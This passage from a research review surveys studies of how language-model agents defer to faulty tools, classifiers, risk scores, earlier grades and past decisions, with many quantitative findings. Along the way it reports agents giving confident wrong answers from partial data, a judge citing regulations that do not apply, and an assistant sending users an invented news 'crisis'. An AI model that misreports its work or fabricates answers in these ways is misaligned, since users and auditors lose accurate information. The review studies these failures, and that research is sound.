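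The *oracle gap* is the difference in accuracy between the model and an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever any available source has one. For Wang and Vemuri's largest model, the gap was between 12 and 22 percentage points. This is an upper limit on what better judgment could have gained. The gap can never be negative, and much of it may be luck. If three people guess the result of a coin toss at random, at least one of them will be right 87.5% of the time, but this does not help anyone predict the coin. When Wang and Vemuri tried to choose between sources using information available at the time, such as the classifier's confidence, their best method recovered only a sixth to a third of the gap. Their oracle could also use answers from an agent that looked up the labels of neighbouring papers, a tool that the agent with the classifier did not have.

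The last measure is whether the model would have done better with no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept an agent's instructions and procedure the same and changed only what its searches returned. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with faithful results, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with paragraphs from the wrong pages. (The score, called F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.) The agent therefore did worse with the wrong paragraphs than with no evidence.

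This comparison also gives a break-even point. Kawada and Kellis show that using a tool pays only if its reliability exceeds

(score without the tool − score with wrong outputs) / (score with right outputs − score with wrong outputs)

For search to be worth using, Qwen2.5-7B's searches would have to be faithful 44% of the time (17.6/40.1). GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions, so its searches would have to be faithful 79% of the time. A more capable model needs a more reliable tool because bad results can lower its score by more, so the reliability a tool needs depends on the model.

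These thresholds assume that the searches for a given question are either all faithful or all wrong. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 39.1. A gain over working alone also doesn't rule out over-reliance. The students in Skitka's study did better with their aid than without it, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Could an override be rational?

Even an override may be the right decision at the time. A model that is right only 60% of the time on a question will pass Yang and colleagues' two-out-of-three test 65% of the time. If a 90% accurate tool then contradicts it on a yes-or-no question, the model's answer has only a 14% chance of being right, so the model should defer to the tool. If the tool is wrong, the experiment counts this reasonable decision as an override.

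Drawing more samples addresses part of this objection. Kawada and Kellis drew 48 answers to each problem before showing the model any tool output, which gives a much better estimate of how often the model is right on its own. In one condition, Kumaran and colleagues hid both the model's earlier answer and the adviser's, to measure how often the model changed its answer because of chance or small differences in the prompt.

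Besides knowing *p*, researchers need to control what the model can know about the tool's reliability. A code executor almost never makes arithmetic errors in ordinary use, and the experimenters don't tell the model that they have tampered with the one it is using. If the model is right 93% of the time and can reasonably expect the executor to be right 99% of the time, it should still follow the executor.

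One way to test for over-reliance is to have a tool return outputs that no working tool would produce. Yang and colleagues altered search results to name "11" as the German chancellor. A search engine's good general record is no reason to believe that, but agents adopted unrelated answers of this kind in more than one in ten runs. This is better evidence of over-reliance than a higher adoption rate for plausible errors would be.

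Another way is to state the source's accuracy and vary it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option exam questions with a suggested answer from a predictor of stated accuracy. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its suggestion should have no effect. A suggestion from a less accurate predictor should make that answer less likely. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen 3.5 2B and by 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also moved towards the suggestion when told the predictor was never right, which doubt about the stated accuracy would hardly explain. Both models are very small, and larger ones may do better.

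*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested more capable models and included costs. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a task, pay for a check or take over. The rules gave every probability and price, so the researchers could compute the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3%.

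A model can respond to evidence about a partner and still make the wrong choice. Chu and Huang also showed the models 36 pairs of histories to test whether they changed their reliance on a partner when the evidence called for it. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but made the best choice for both histories in only 31. For example, it correctly moved to a stricter contract after a partner failed, but both contracts were stricter than necessary. Sonnet also paid for a check in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth the price. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by only 0.046.

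## Do models abandon correct answers when a tool is wrong?

Models often abandon correct answers when a tool is wrong. Yang and colleagues gave fourteen models plausible but wrong outputs from three tools. On questions the models could answer correctly by themselves, they repeated the wrong answer 56.4% of the time when it came from a web search, 33.5% when it came from a code executor and 26.8% when it came from a summarising model.

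Researchers had seen signs of this by 2024. That year, according to Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), Sun and colleagues gave models a deliberately faulty calculator, and the models often accepted wrong results that came without an error message. *ClashEval*, also from 2024, measured how much models relied on incorrect passages when they had answered correctly without them, and how this related to the size of the error and the models' earlier confidence. Yang and colleagues instead used models as agents that wrote their own search queries and decided when to stop.

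### Three corrupted tools

The search test used 418 factual questions, each labeled by how quickly its answer changes. Agents received up to five real search results at a time, after a language model had rewritten them to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen and to remove the right answer, even from the web addresses. In the plausible version, the wrong answer had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, it was Olaf Scholz, who had left office. One implausible version used the answer to a different question, such as the "11" described earlier. Another used an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an absurd number, such as the year 54543.

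In the second test, agents had to summarise three named papers or novels. They could not read the documents but could ask another language model for a five-sentence summary of each. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. In a second version, they kept all the true claims and added a false one.

The code executor had to solve 300 problems that each required a single operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. It ran the agent's program correctly, then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor fixed for that problem. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 in the plausible version and between 2 and 101 in the implausible one. For half of the problems, it also reversed the sign. A true result of 200 might come back as 230 or −230.

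These are the averages for the plausible errors, with the most and least resistant model for each tool:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | Lowest override rate | Highest override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 21.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 76.4% (GPT-5.4 nano) |
| Summarising model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14.1% (Gemma 4 31B) | 49.0% (Gemma 4 12B) |
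| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% (Muse Glimmer 30B) | 60.2% (GPT-5.4 nano) |

A model that resists one tool's errors may still accept another's. Muse Glimmer 30B almost never gave up a correct calculation, but it gave up 59.1% of its correct answers to factual questions. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but they followed the faulty executor on about half or more of the problems they could solve.

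Agents adopted implausible outputs less often. They repeated 12.6% of the unrelated search answers and 36.9% of the invented ones. An invented name is harder to rule out, since someone unknown to the model might have taken office after its training ended. Correct arithmetic answers don't change after training, yet agents adopted 24.5% of results that were wrong by a factor of more than two.

The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from outputs with the wrong sign. Anyone can tell the sign of a product without multiplying, and a positive number raised to any power stays positive. Models still gave up 15.5% of their correct answers when the output had the wrong sign, and GPT-5.4 nano gave up 44.4%. When the output was wrong but had the right sign, models gave up 50.9% on average. The overall figure of 33.5% would have been much higher if half of the errors had not reversed the sign.

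Models also kept their own answers more often when the answer was easy to check. The override rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.7% for logarithms.

Models deferred to the search engine almost as often on facts that never change as on the fastest-changing ones, with override rates of 53.9% and 56.1%. For instance, all fourteen models knew that the first animal to orbit the Earth was the dog Laika. After reading the altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but never went into orbit. A model might reasonably defer to a search engine because facts can change after its training, but the similar rates suggest that this wasn't the main reason.

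The figures for summaries are harder to interpret. The override rate was 18.8% for well-known papers that were available before the models' training ended, and 49.4% for papers published after every model's training had ended. A model that described one of the newer papers correctly without help must have guessed from the title, so it would be sensible to drop that guess after reading what looks like a summary.

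Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a wrong output from the search engine or the code executor contained a warning to the user, and two thirds of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer. Some models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning but not in their answer.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 of the questions with four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted the plausible wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, and their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. They did better than the average of the original fourteen models, although Gemini 3.7 Flash, tested on the full set, did better than all four. These estimates are rough because each model answered each question only once without the tool and once with it. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5's override rate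 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

Larger models usually resisted tool errors better than smaller models in the same family. Gemma 4 31B repeated 22.5% of the false claims in summaries, while Gemma 4 12B repeated 61.4%. But with the code executor, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B adopted 58.0% of wrong results, slightly more than the 54.6% for GPT-OSS 20B.

Most people use agents for more than single multiplications and simple factual questions, so the researchers also tested harder tasks. On questions that require combining several facts, three models had an average override rate of 47.3%. On arithmetic word problems, seven models averaged 21.4%, but the rates varied widely. Gemma 4 12B abandoned 1.1% of its correct answers, while DeepSeek V4 Flash abandoned 35.7%.

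The most alarming figure, an override rate of 91.9%, is weak evidence of over-reliance. It comes from multiple-choice questions about long texts that the agents could not see. The agents relied on another model's reading report, and the researchers altered its decisive sentence. Without the report, the agents chose the right option 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so many of the correct answers they gave up were presumably lucky guesses. Someone who hasn't read a book should also generally believe a report by someone who has.

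A further test combined two tools. In each of its 54 problems, the model had to find a literary fact, convert it into a number using a supplied table, and do a calculation with that number. Six models looked up the fact with a search engine or the summarising model and did the calculation with the code executor. When both tools were correct, they solved more than 98% of the problems. When both were wrong, they solved 19.8% with the search engine and 26.2% with the summarising model. Override rates for the individual tools ranged from 48% to 66%. Accuracy was lower than these rates because a model can fail a problem by accepting either tool's error.

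### Errors that arrive without a message

Yang and colleagues' tools never reported a fault. Kraishan tested whether that matters by having six models attempt 24 tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar settings. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Some calls failed with an explicit error because the tool had timed out, become unavailable or stopped accepting a parameter. Others appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value of the right kind, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A language model then read the response that followed and judged whether the tested model had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a person's in 86% of the trials that both assessed.

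Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a well-formed wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They reported problems in 26.8% of trials even when the call had worked properly. If they would have complained at that rate whatever the tool returned, the wrong value prompted a complaint in only about 44% of the remaining trials, compared with 88% for an explicit error. The rates were almost identical for the three kinds of explicit error, even though each kind requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of what a tool returns.

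Agents could not have detected some of the errors they missed. An agent can catch a fuel reading that exceeds the tank's capacity, one of Kraishan's examples, but it has no way to tell that a share price is wrong by 20%. The 41% of wrong values that passed without comment therefore overstates how often agents missed errors they could have caught.

The wrong values did little measurable damage to the tasks. In 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, the simulated accounts and files ended in the same state as in a run without faults. But two runs without faults matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so a modest effect would be hard to see. This comparison would also miss an agent that left every file correct but reported a wrong number to the user.

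Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded agents' final answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, real databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Across 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time and gave a wrong or unsupported one 17.3% of the time. In the other 37.1%, they either said they couldn't get the data or gave no result. The rate of wrong answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

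Agents gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15.3% when it refused access to a file. They usually reported the failure when access was refused. In one run with partial data, an agent summed the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct total was $48,750.

Different faults affected different tasks, so for a fairer comparison the researchers made the same call fail in three ways. The model answered wrongly in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

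The agent in the revenue example added up the rows that the database returned, which is better described as an omission error than as fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues point out that agents seldom tried again. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. But the fault was persistent, so repeating the call would have returned the same kind of bad data. To find the error, an agent would have had to count the rows or use another tool, and the output contained no sign that this was necessary.

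### Worse than no tool

The search experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that a faulty tool can be worse than no tool. Even when the wrong pages were close to the topic of the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, compared with 22.3 without evidence.

A small test with a calculator gave a similar result. On 100 mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 83% of the time with a working calculator, 52% without calculator results, and 14% when the results were wrong by about 10%.

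These scores show how much a bad tool lowers accuracy, but a low score doesn't always mean that the model accepted the tool's output. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 84.2% of claims with proper evidence, 67.1% with none and 11.0% with paragraphs from the wrong pages, which is worse than random guessing. Those paragraphs were mostly irrelevant, and FEVER normally allows a model to answer that it doesn't have enough information. Some of the agents may have chosen that answer, which fairly describes the evidence they received but makes no use of what the model had learned in training.

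The harm from misleading searches depended on whether the agent had a chance to recover. GPT-4o performed much better than Qwen2.5-7B when only the first search was misleading, but both models' performance collapsed when every search was. The models in this study are old, and newer ones might stop relying on a bad search engine sooner.

### Does reasoning help?

Many models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which should give them a chance to catch an error. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

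Yang and colleagues compared two Qwen3 models with and without this extra reasoning. In the search test, reasoning lowered the override rate from 66.4% to 44.1% for the larger model and from 75.2% to 38.5% for the smaller one. With the code executor, the rate fell from 34.0% to 17.0% for the larger model and from 52.2% to 37.0% for the smaller one. With summaries, it rose slightly for both. The lack of improvement with summaries is not very surprising, because more reasoning can't recover the contents of a document the model has never seen.

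When Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning that their agents normally wrote between tool calls, the share of wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of right answers stayed the same. So the agents gave confident wrong answers in cases where they would otherwise have admitted failure.

Kraishan found the opposite in three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning model in each pair treated a smaller share of faults as problems than the other model did, by 9.3 percentage points on average and by 16.6 points for Qwen. The reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change what they did next. The two groups completed the tasks about equally often.

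The studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote something about it, whereas the other two studies graded the final answer. A model that works through a suspicious value in its private reasoning and then tries another approach without mentioning it would count as missing the fault under Kraishan's measure. This would fit the finding that reasoning models changed course more often, but it would not explain why changing course didn't help them finish. Kraishan also warns that one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

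On balance, reasoning probably makes a model less likely to repeat a wrong output, but both Qwen3 models still abandoned around 40% of their correct answers after a misleading search.

### Are real tool failures like these?

These experiments arguably test models on failures that rarely occur. Real search engines do not remove the correct answer from every result, and real code executors do not multiply their output by 1.15. An agent that reads five results naming Albert II, and none naming Laika, has some reason to doubt its memory. Yang and colleagues also instructed agents to use the code executor, so the agents may have thought their task was to report its output.

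*AgentAbstain* partly answers this objection, because its tasks leave the contrary evidence in place. In one group of tasks, two tool outputs contradict each other, such as when a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 and an official registry gives 2025. The agent should decline or ask for clarification. Each task is paired with one that has no contradiction, and an agent gets credit only for handling both correctly. The seventeen models averaged 28% on this group, the lowest of the benchmark's eight groups. Across all tasks in which the problem emerged during tool use, the agent had already received the output that revealed the problem in 74% of the cases where it wrongly went ahead.

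Real failures seem to differ from those in most experiments. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for faults in fifteen scientific databases and similar resources that agents can query. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned inadequate output, and nothing disclosed this. Missing data was the most common problem (38 cases), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). Only six cases involved mismatched, incorrect or ambiguous data. The researchers tested for faults they already suspected, so these counts don't measure how often such tools fail.

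If real tools fail mostly by leaving out data, the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues is the closest to real use. Partial data produced more wrong answers in that experiment than any other fault. The failures in Yang and colleagues' study may be stranger than most real ones, but a model that checks the tool's output has a chance of noticing a strange error.

Errors that nobody planted can also lead to very strange failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal assistant built on language models. In one, a bug saved a web server's error page where the model expected to find news. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which had not happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. About 70% of the silent failures were discovered only because a person read the output and noticed that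 something was wrong. That figure can't be generalised, because it comes from a single system and Wu selected incidents that automatic checks had missed.

There is less evidence on how often tools fail. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a detector that learns what a tool's outputs normally look like and flags departures from that pattern. They ran it on real recorded responses from 427 public services. The recording system had marked all of these as successful, but the detector flagged 0.80% of the responses. Some were real failures, such as an error message about an invalid airport code. Others were probably harmless changes of format, and the researchers did not check every flag. In a separate test with faults modelled on Wu's incidents, the detector caught about 46% of the faults, and it caught none of those where the output had been cut short. The true failure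 rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.80%.

A model is no more likely to reject a wrong output when wrong outputs are rare, but it loses fewer correct answers overall. If 1% of searches mislead a model, and it then gives up a correct answer 56.4% of the time, it would lose between five and six correct answers in 1,000 questions that it could have answered alone. It would probably gain far more on questions it could not have answered alone.

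The risk of receiving a wrong output rises with the number of tool calls. An agent that makes 50 calls, each with a 1% chance of a wrong output, has about a 39% chance of receiving at least one. That assumes failures are spread evenly, but they don't seem to be, since all of the responses that Panthi and Abdelfattah flagged came from 54 of the 427 services. An agent that depends on one of those 54 could encounter silent failures regularly, even though most agents might rarely encounter one.

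## Do models defer to classifiers, risk scores and earlier verdicts?

The search engines and code executors in those experiments gave the model facts and numbers that it still had to use, whereas a classifier can give it a verdict on the question it has to decide, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or a message breaks the rules. Models often follow such verdicts. How closely they follow them seems to depend mostly on whether they can interpret the other evidence.

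### What a copied verdict costs

A company that already has a classifier usually adds a reviewer to get a second opinion. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of bad cases, a reviewer working alone misses 20%, their errors are independent, and the company stops every case that either flags. Of 1,000 bad cases, the classifier misses 100 and the reviewer catches 80 of those, so 20 (2%) get through.

Now suppose the reviewer still examines every case but sees the classifier's result first and copies a "clear" nine times in ten. It copies 90 of the classifier's 100 misses, judges the other ten itself and catches eight, so 92 bad cases, or 9.2%, get through.

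Overall accuracy can hide this loss or even make it look like a gain. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 transactions are fraudulent, and that the classifier and the reviewer also each flag 5% of honest transactions by mistake, again independently. With an independent reviewer, the company stops about 9,650 honest transactions and misses 20 frauds. With the copying reviewer, it stops about 5,420 honest transactions and misses 92 frauds, yet accuracy rises from 90.3% to 94.5%.

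The 2% figure is too low, because two systems reading the same data tend to fail on the same cases. If the reviewer working alone would miss half of the bad cases that the classifier misses, 5% of all bad cases get through without copying and 9.5% with copying. Copying does less damage when the reviewer would have caught fewer of the classifier's misses on its own.

### An agent with a classifier as its tool

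Wang and Vemuri's study is the most direct test of a model that can consult a classifier. They trained a graph neural network, a classifier that learns from items and the links between them, on about 169,000 scientific papers connected by citations. They froze it so its answers could not change during the experiment. The language model agent received a paper's title and abstract and had to choose the paper's subject.

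The classifier's outputs came from three separate tool calls. The first returned the paper's predicted subject with a confidence figure, the second returned the probability of a link to a neighbouring paper, and the third returned an anomaly score. According to the agent's instructions, a higher anomaly score meant the classifier was more likely to be wrong about that paper.

The largest model's answers almost always matched the classifier's, but they matched the answers it gave without any tool on only 17% to 37% of papers. In 83% of queries, the agent made only one of the six calls it was allowed. It read the predicted subject and stopped without requesting the score meant to help it detect errors.

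Since the classifier was more accurate than the agent, the agent's failure to look further is more worrying than its agreement with the classifier. An agent that never requests information about likely errors can't tell when the classifier is wrong. But Wang and Vemuri don't report how well the anomaly score predicted the classifier's errors, so it isn't clear that requesting it would have helped.

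Wang and Vemuri also compared four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), rarely made a valid tool call. In the other three, agreement with the classifier rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. They conclude that more capable models defer more completely.

The larger models may instead have been better at following good advice. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed with the classifier, it was usually wrong, and its accuracy was 12 to 28 percentage points below the classifier's. Nearly all of the rise also came between the two smaller sizes, which is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

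There is better evidence that deference can lose more accuracy as models improve. An agent that keeps copying a frozen classifier stays only as accurate as the classifier, even as its alternatives get better. On papers whose neighbours mostly share their subject, a 7-billion-parameter agent that looked up the neighbours' subjects was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the classifier. The smaller agents could not beat the classifier this way.

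The prompt told the agent to gather evidence with its tools before answering, which partly explains why it called the classifier, but the prompt did not tell it to adopt the result. Agreement was also near-total on a set of Wikipedia articles (96% to 100%), but not in other model families. With an English version of the originally Chinese prompt, Qwen still agreed with the classifier 98% of the time, while Mistral 7B agreed only 53% of the time and OLMo 2 7B only 60%. Mistral and OLMo were right on 32% and 36% of papers, respectively, and the classifier was right on 49%, so both models would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answer.

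### A risk score in a money-laundering review

Companies rarely leave a decision to one classifier and one model. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits a longer chain that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. One detector scores the transaction and another scores the wallets linked to it. A language model gathers evidence, a second step retrieves relevant regulations, and a model acting as judge returns a verdict with citations. A further check cancels the judge's flag if the cited regulations don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags the transaction if a linked wallet scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge decided.

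The pipeline flagged 58.7% of 120 test cases. To measure each component's contribution, the researchers switched components on and off in every combination and averaged how much each one changed the chance of a flag (its Shapley value). The fixed rule added 55.4 percentage points, about 94% of the total. The judge added 11.9 points, and the citation check subtracted 8.7.

All the flags the judge added were on legitimate transactions. The rule was not much better at telling illicit transactions from legitimate ones. On new cases chosen to be hard, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, and all of those flags came from the rule.

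Someone could easily run this pipeline without noticing that the judge contributes almost nothing. When the researchers shortened the space for the judge's prompt, as the software had done without warning in their first runs, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases, but the pipeline still flagged about 58% of transactions.

The researchers then tested the judge alone on 76 sets of evidence, presenting each set once with a risk score of 0.10 and once with a score of 0.90, and changing nothing else. Some sets described a case in words and included the relevant regulation. Others contained real Bitcoin data with anonymised features, so the model saw numbers with no indication of what they measured. The pipeline's own prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to a risk level derived from the score. A neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate.

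The table shows how many percentage points the share of flagged cases changed when the score rose from 0.10 to 0.90. The change would be 0 for a judge that ignored the score and 100 for one that relied only on it.

| Judge | Described cases, pipeline prompt | Described cases, neutral prompt | Anonymous data, pipeline prompt | Anonymous data, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
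| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The values of 100 under the pipeline prompt are weak evidence of bias, because the prompt contained instructions to behave in roughly that way. The 0 in the last column isn't a sign of good judgment either, because that model never flagged anything.

Llama 70B nearly ignored the score when the transaction's features were readable and followed it completely when they weren't. A sensible reviewer would do much the same. The real detector ranks an illicit transaction above a legitimate one 87% of the time, and Chaughule and colleagues agree that deferring to it is not irrational when the features are unreadable. With the score hidden, Llama 8B flagged 89% of the illicit transactions and 87% of the legitimate ones, so it could barely tell them apart and would lose little by deferring.

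Models over-relied on the score most clearly when it contradicted facts they could read. The researchers gave clear violations a score of 0.10 and compliant cases 0.90. Under the pipeline prompt, Llama 8B followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, Qwen 14B in 42% and Llama 70B in 16%. These cases were easy, since the researchers wrote them and several of the violations paraphrase the rule they break. Llama 70B dates from 2024, and a current model might well do better.

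Final decisions can also hide this behaviour. Across the 120 Bitcoin cases, the judge, Llama 8B, flagged no cases at scores of 0.1 or 0.3, 15% at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7 or above. Yet the pipeline's final flag rate moved by only 3.7 percentage points, because the citation check rejected most of the judge's flags and the fixed rule decided the rest. Someone who varied the score and looked only at the final output would wrongly conclude that the judge wasn't following the score.

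The judge's written reasons were also a poor guide to its decisions. When the researchers replaced the regulations in each case with ones that did not apply, Llama 8B still flagged 90% of the violations, and in 50 of its 123 flags it quoted an inapplicable regulation as the basis. The facts did describe violations, so they may have been correctly flagged, but the citations would have misled an auditor about why the model raised the flags.

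A model's verdict can change because the model is inconsistent, rather than because it defers. Chaughule and colleagues also tested RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address looks. Adding false high-risk tags changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses, but running the model twice on identical inputs changed just as many. The tags therefore had no measurable effect beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency.

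### Earlier scores and labels

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade text, including other models' output. If a draft fails, a model revises it and the judge grades it again, sometimes with the previous score still in context. That score might act as an anchor, a number or verdict that pulls a later judgment towards itself. In the classic experiment on people, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

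*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for the same effect. The models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition they received only the text and the grading criteria. In another they also received an attempt number, a previous score and a note that the text was a revision. The researchers drew the previous score at random from scores below 4.

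Seven of the eight models gave the same texts lower grades when they saw the note and the score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

It is less certain that the number itself was responsible. On one story, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 without the note to 4.36 with it. With the note, its grade nearly always began with a 4, whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model may have been responding to the information that an earlier attempt had failed. But on a different text, its grades rose with the previous score. A real failing grade for an earlier draft is also some evidence about the next one, and the judge had no information showing that the scores were random. *Anchoring* is a fair name for the result, but the experiment doesn't establish that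 a previous score affects models in the same way that a number on a spun wheel affects people.

A second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues is closer to content moderation. It used 441 items from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns comply with the rules. Humans had labelled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had got 219 right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 reviewed the items with and without an earlier label.

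On the 222 items that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right label for 21.6% when it worked alone and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's label, a relative drop of 48%. For the other 219 items, the researchers assigned a wrong label and showed it to GPT-4.1. Of the 167 items it had labeled correctly on its own, it changed 17 (10.18%) to the assigned label.

That override rate is far lower than the 56.4% Yang and colleagues found for corrupted search results, though the task and models differed. Even so, GPT-4.1 corrected 25 of the classifier's errors instead of 48, so the second opinion lost about half its value.

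Those 48 corrections were a modest total. Even without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label on 65.8% of the items the classifier had got wrong, so most of their agreement on these errors was not deference. On the full set, GPT-4.1 alone was right on 215 items, four fewer than the classifier. The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label, so it can't show whether seeing the classifier's real labels would have helped or harmed GPT-4.1 overall.

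Some judges resist wrong labels. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave several model judges reversed labels and found that, under its basic procedure, the labels hardly shifted the judges' verdicts. Under another procedure, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the wrong labels almost completely. The judging procedure can therefore matter as much as the label.

### Past decisions on similar cases

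A verdict on one case can also influence a model's decision on another. Customer-service systems may retrieve past decisions so that the model treats similar requests alike. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a new request and three past cases, then reversed the recorded decisions on those cases.

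In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier on Steam, an online shop. The customer had played for three hours and complained that an update had removed a feature the shop advertised. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours and left other requests to discretion. When three similar cases were marked as denied, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never approved the refund in six attempts. When the same cases were marked as approved, it approved the refund all six times and mentioned "similar past cases" in its reason.

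For 65 borderline requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. On invented policies, the same change raised Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate by 30.9 points. These models are recent, so the effect isn't confined to the older models in the previous experiments.

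Some deference to precedent is reasonable, especially where a policy leaves room for discretion. But the models were instructed to decide by applying the policy to the facts, and in some conditions the recorded decisions contradicted both. Marking the three past cases as approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate from 28.7% to 73.6%, even when the facts of all three called for denial.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. One explanation is that a customer who played for three hours looks worse next to customers who played for less than two. The model seems to have compared the new request with the facts of the old ones but copied their outcomes.

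The copying depended on how closely the past cases resembled the new request and on whether DeepSeek's answers to that request already varied. When the past cases were variants of another request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions shrank to about 9 points, and it was close to zero for requests that DeepSeek always denied without precedents. The researchers had selected their main set because DeepSeek's answers to it varied, so the 41.7-point effect in that set is not an estimate for ordinary requests. But in a system that stores its decisions, one mistaken approval could affect later requests of the same kind, and the decisions on those requests could then become precedents.

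### Medical flags and security alerts

A medical experiment also found that deference depended on doubt. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) told two Gemini 2.5 models that an automated pre-screening system had flagged a particular answer. That answer was wrong. On three sets of text questions, the flag increased how often the models gave that answer by 22 to 53 percentage points. On 183 chest X-rays, the share of wrong readings rose from 40% to 70%.

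On 150 other X-rays, the model had to say whether there was a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. It was right on 143 by itself, and a false flag led to the wrong reading on only one. Devices are usually easy to see, so the model had clear evidence that the flag was wrong. The figures for the first group of X-rays are less certain. In a rerun of a related experiment on 417 images, about half of the individual results changed. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues attribute this to a change in the software that drew marks on the images.

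Written reports can outweigh an image even more. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models a chest X-ray with a text report and asked whether the X-ray was normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the report came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When the researchers replaced the image instead, it was still right 82% of the time, which suggests that it hardly used the image.

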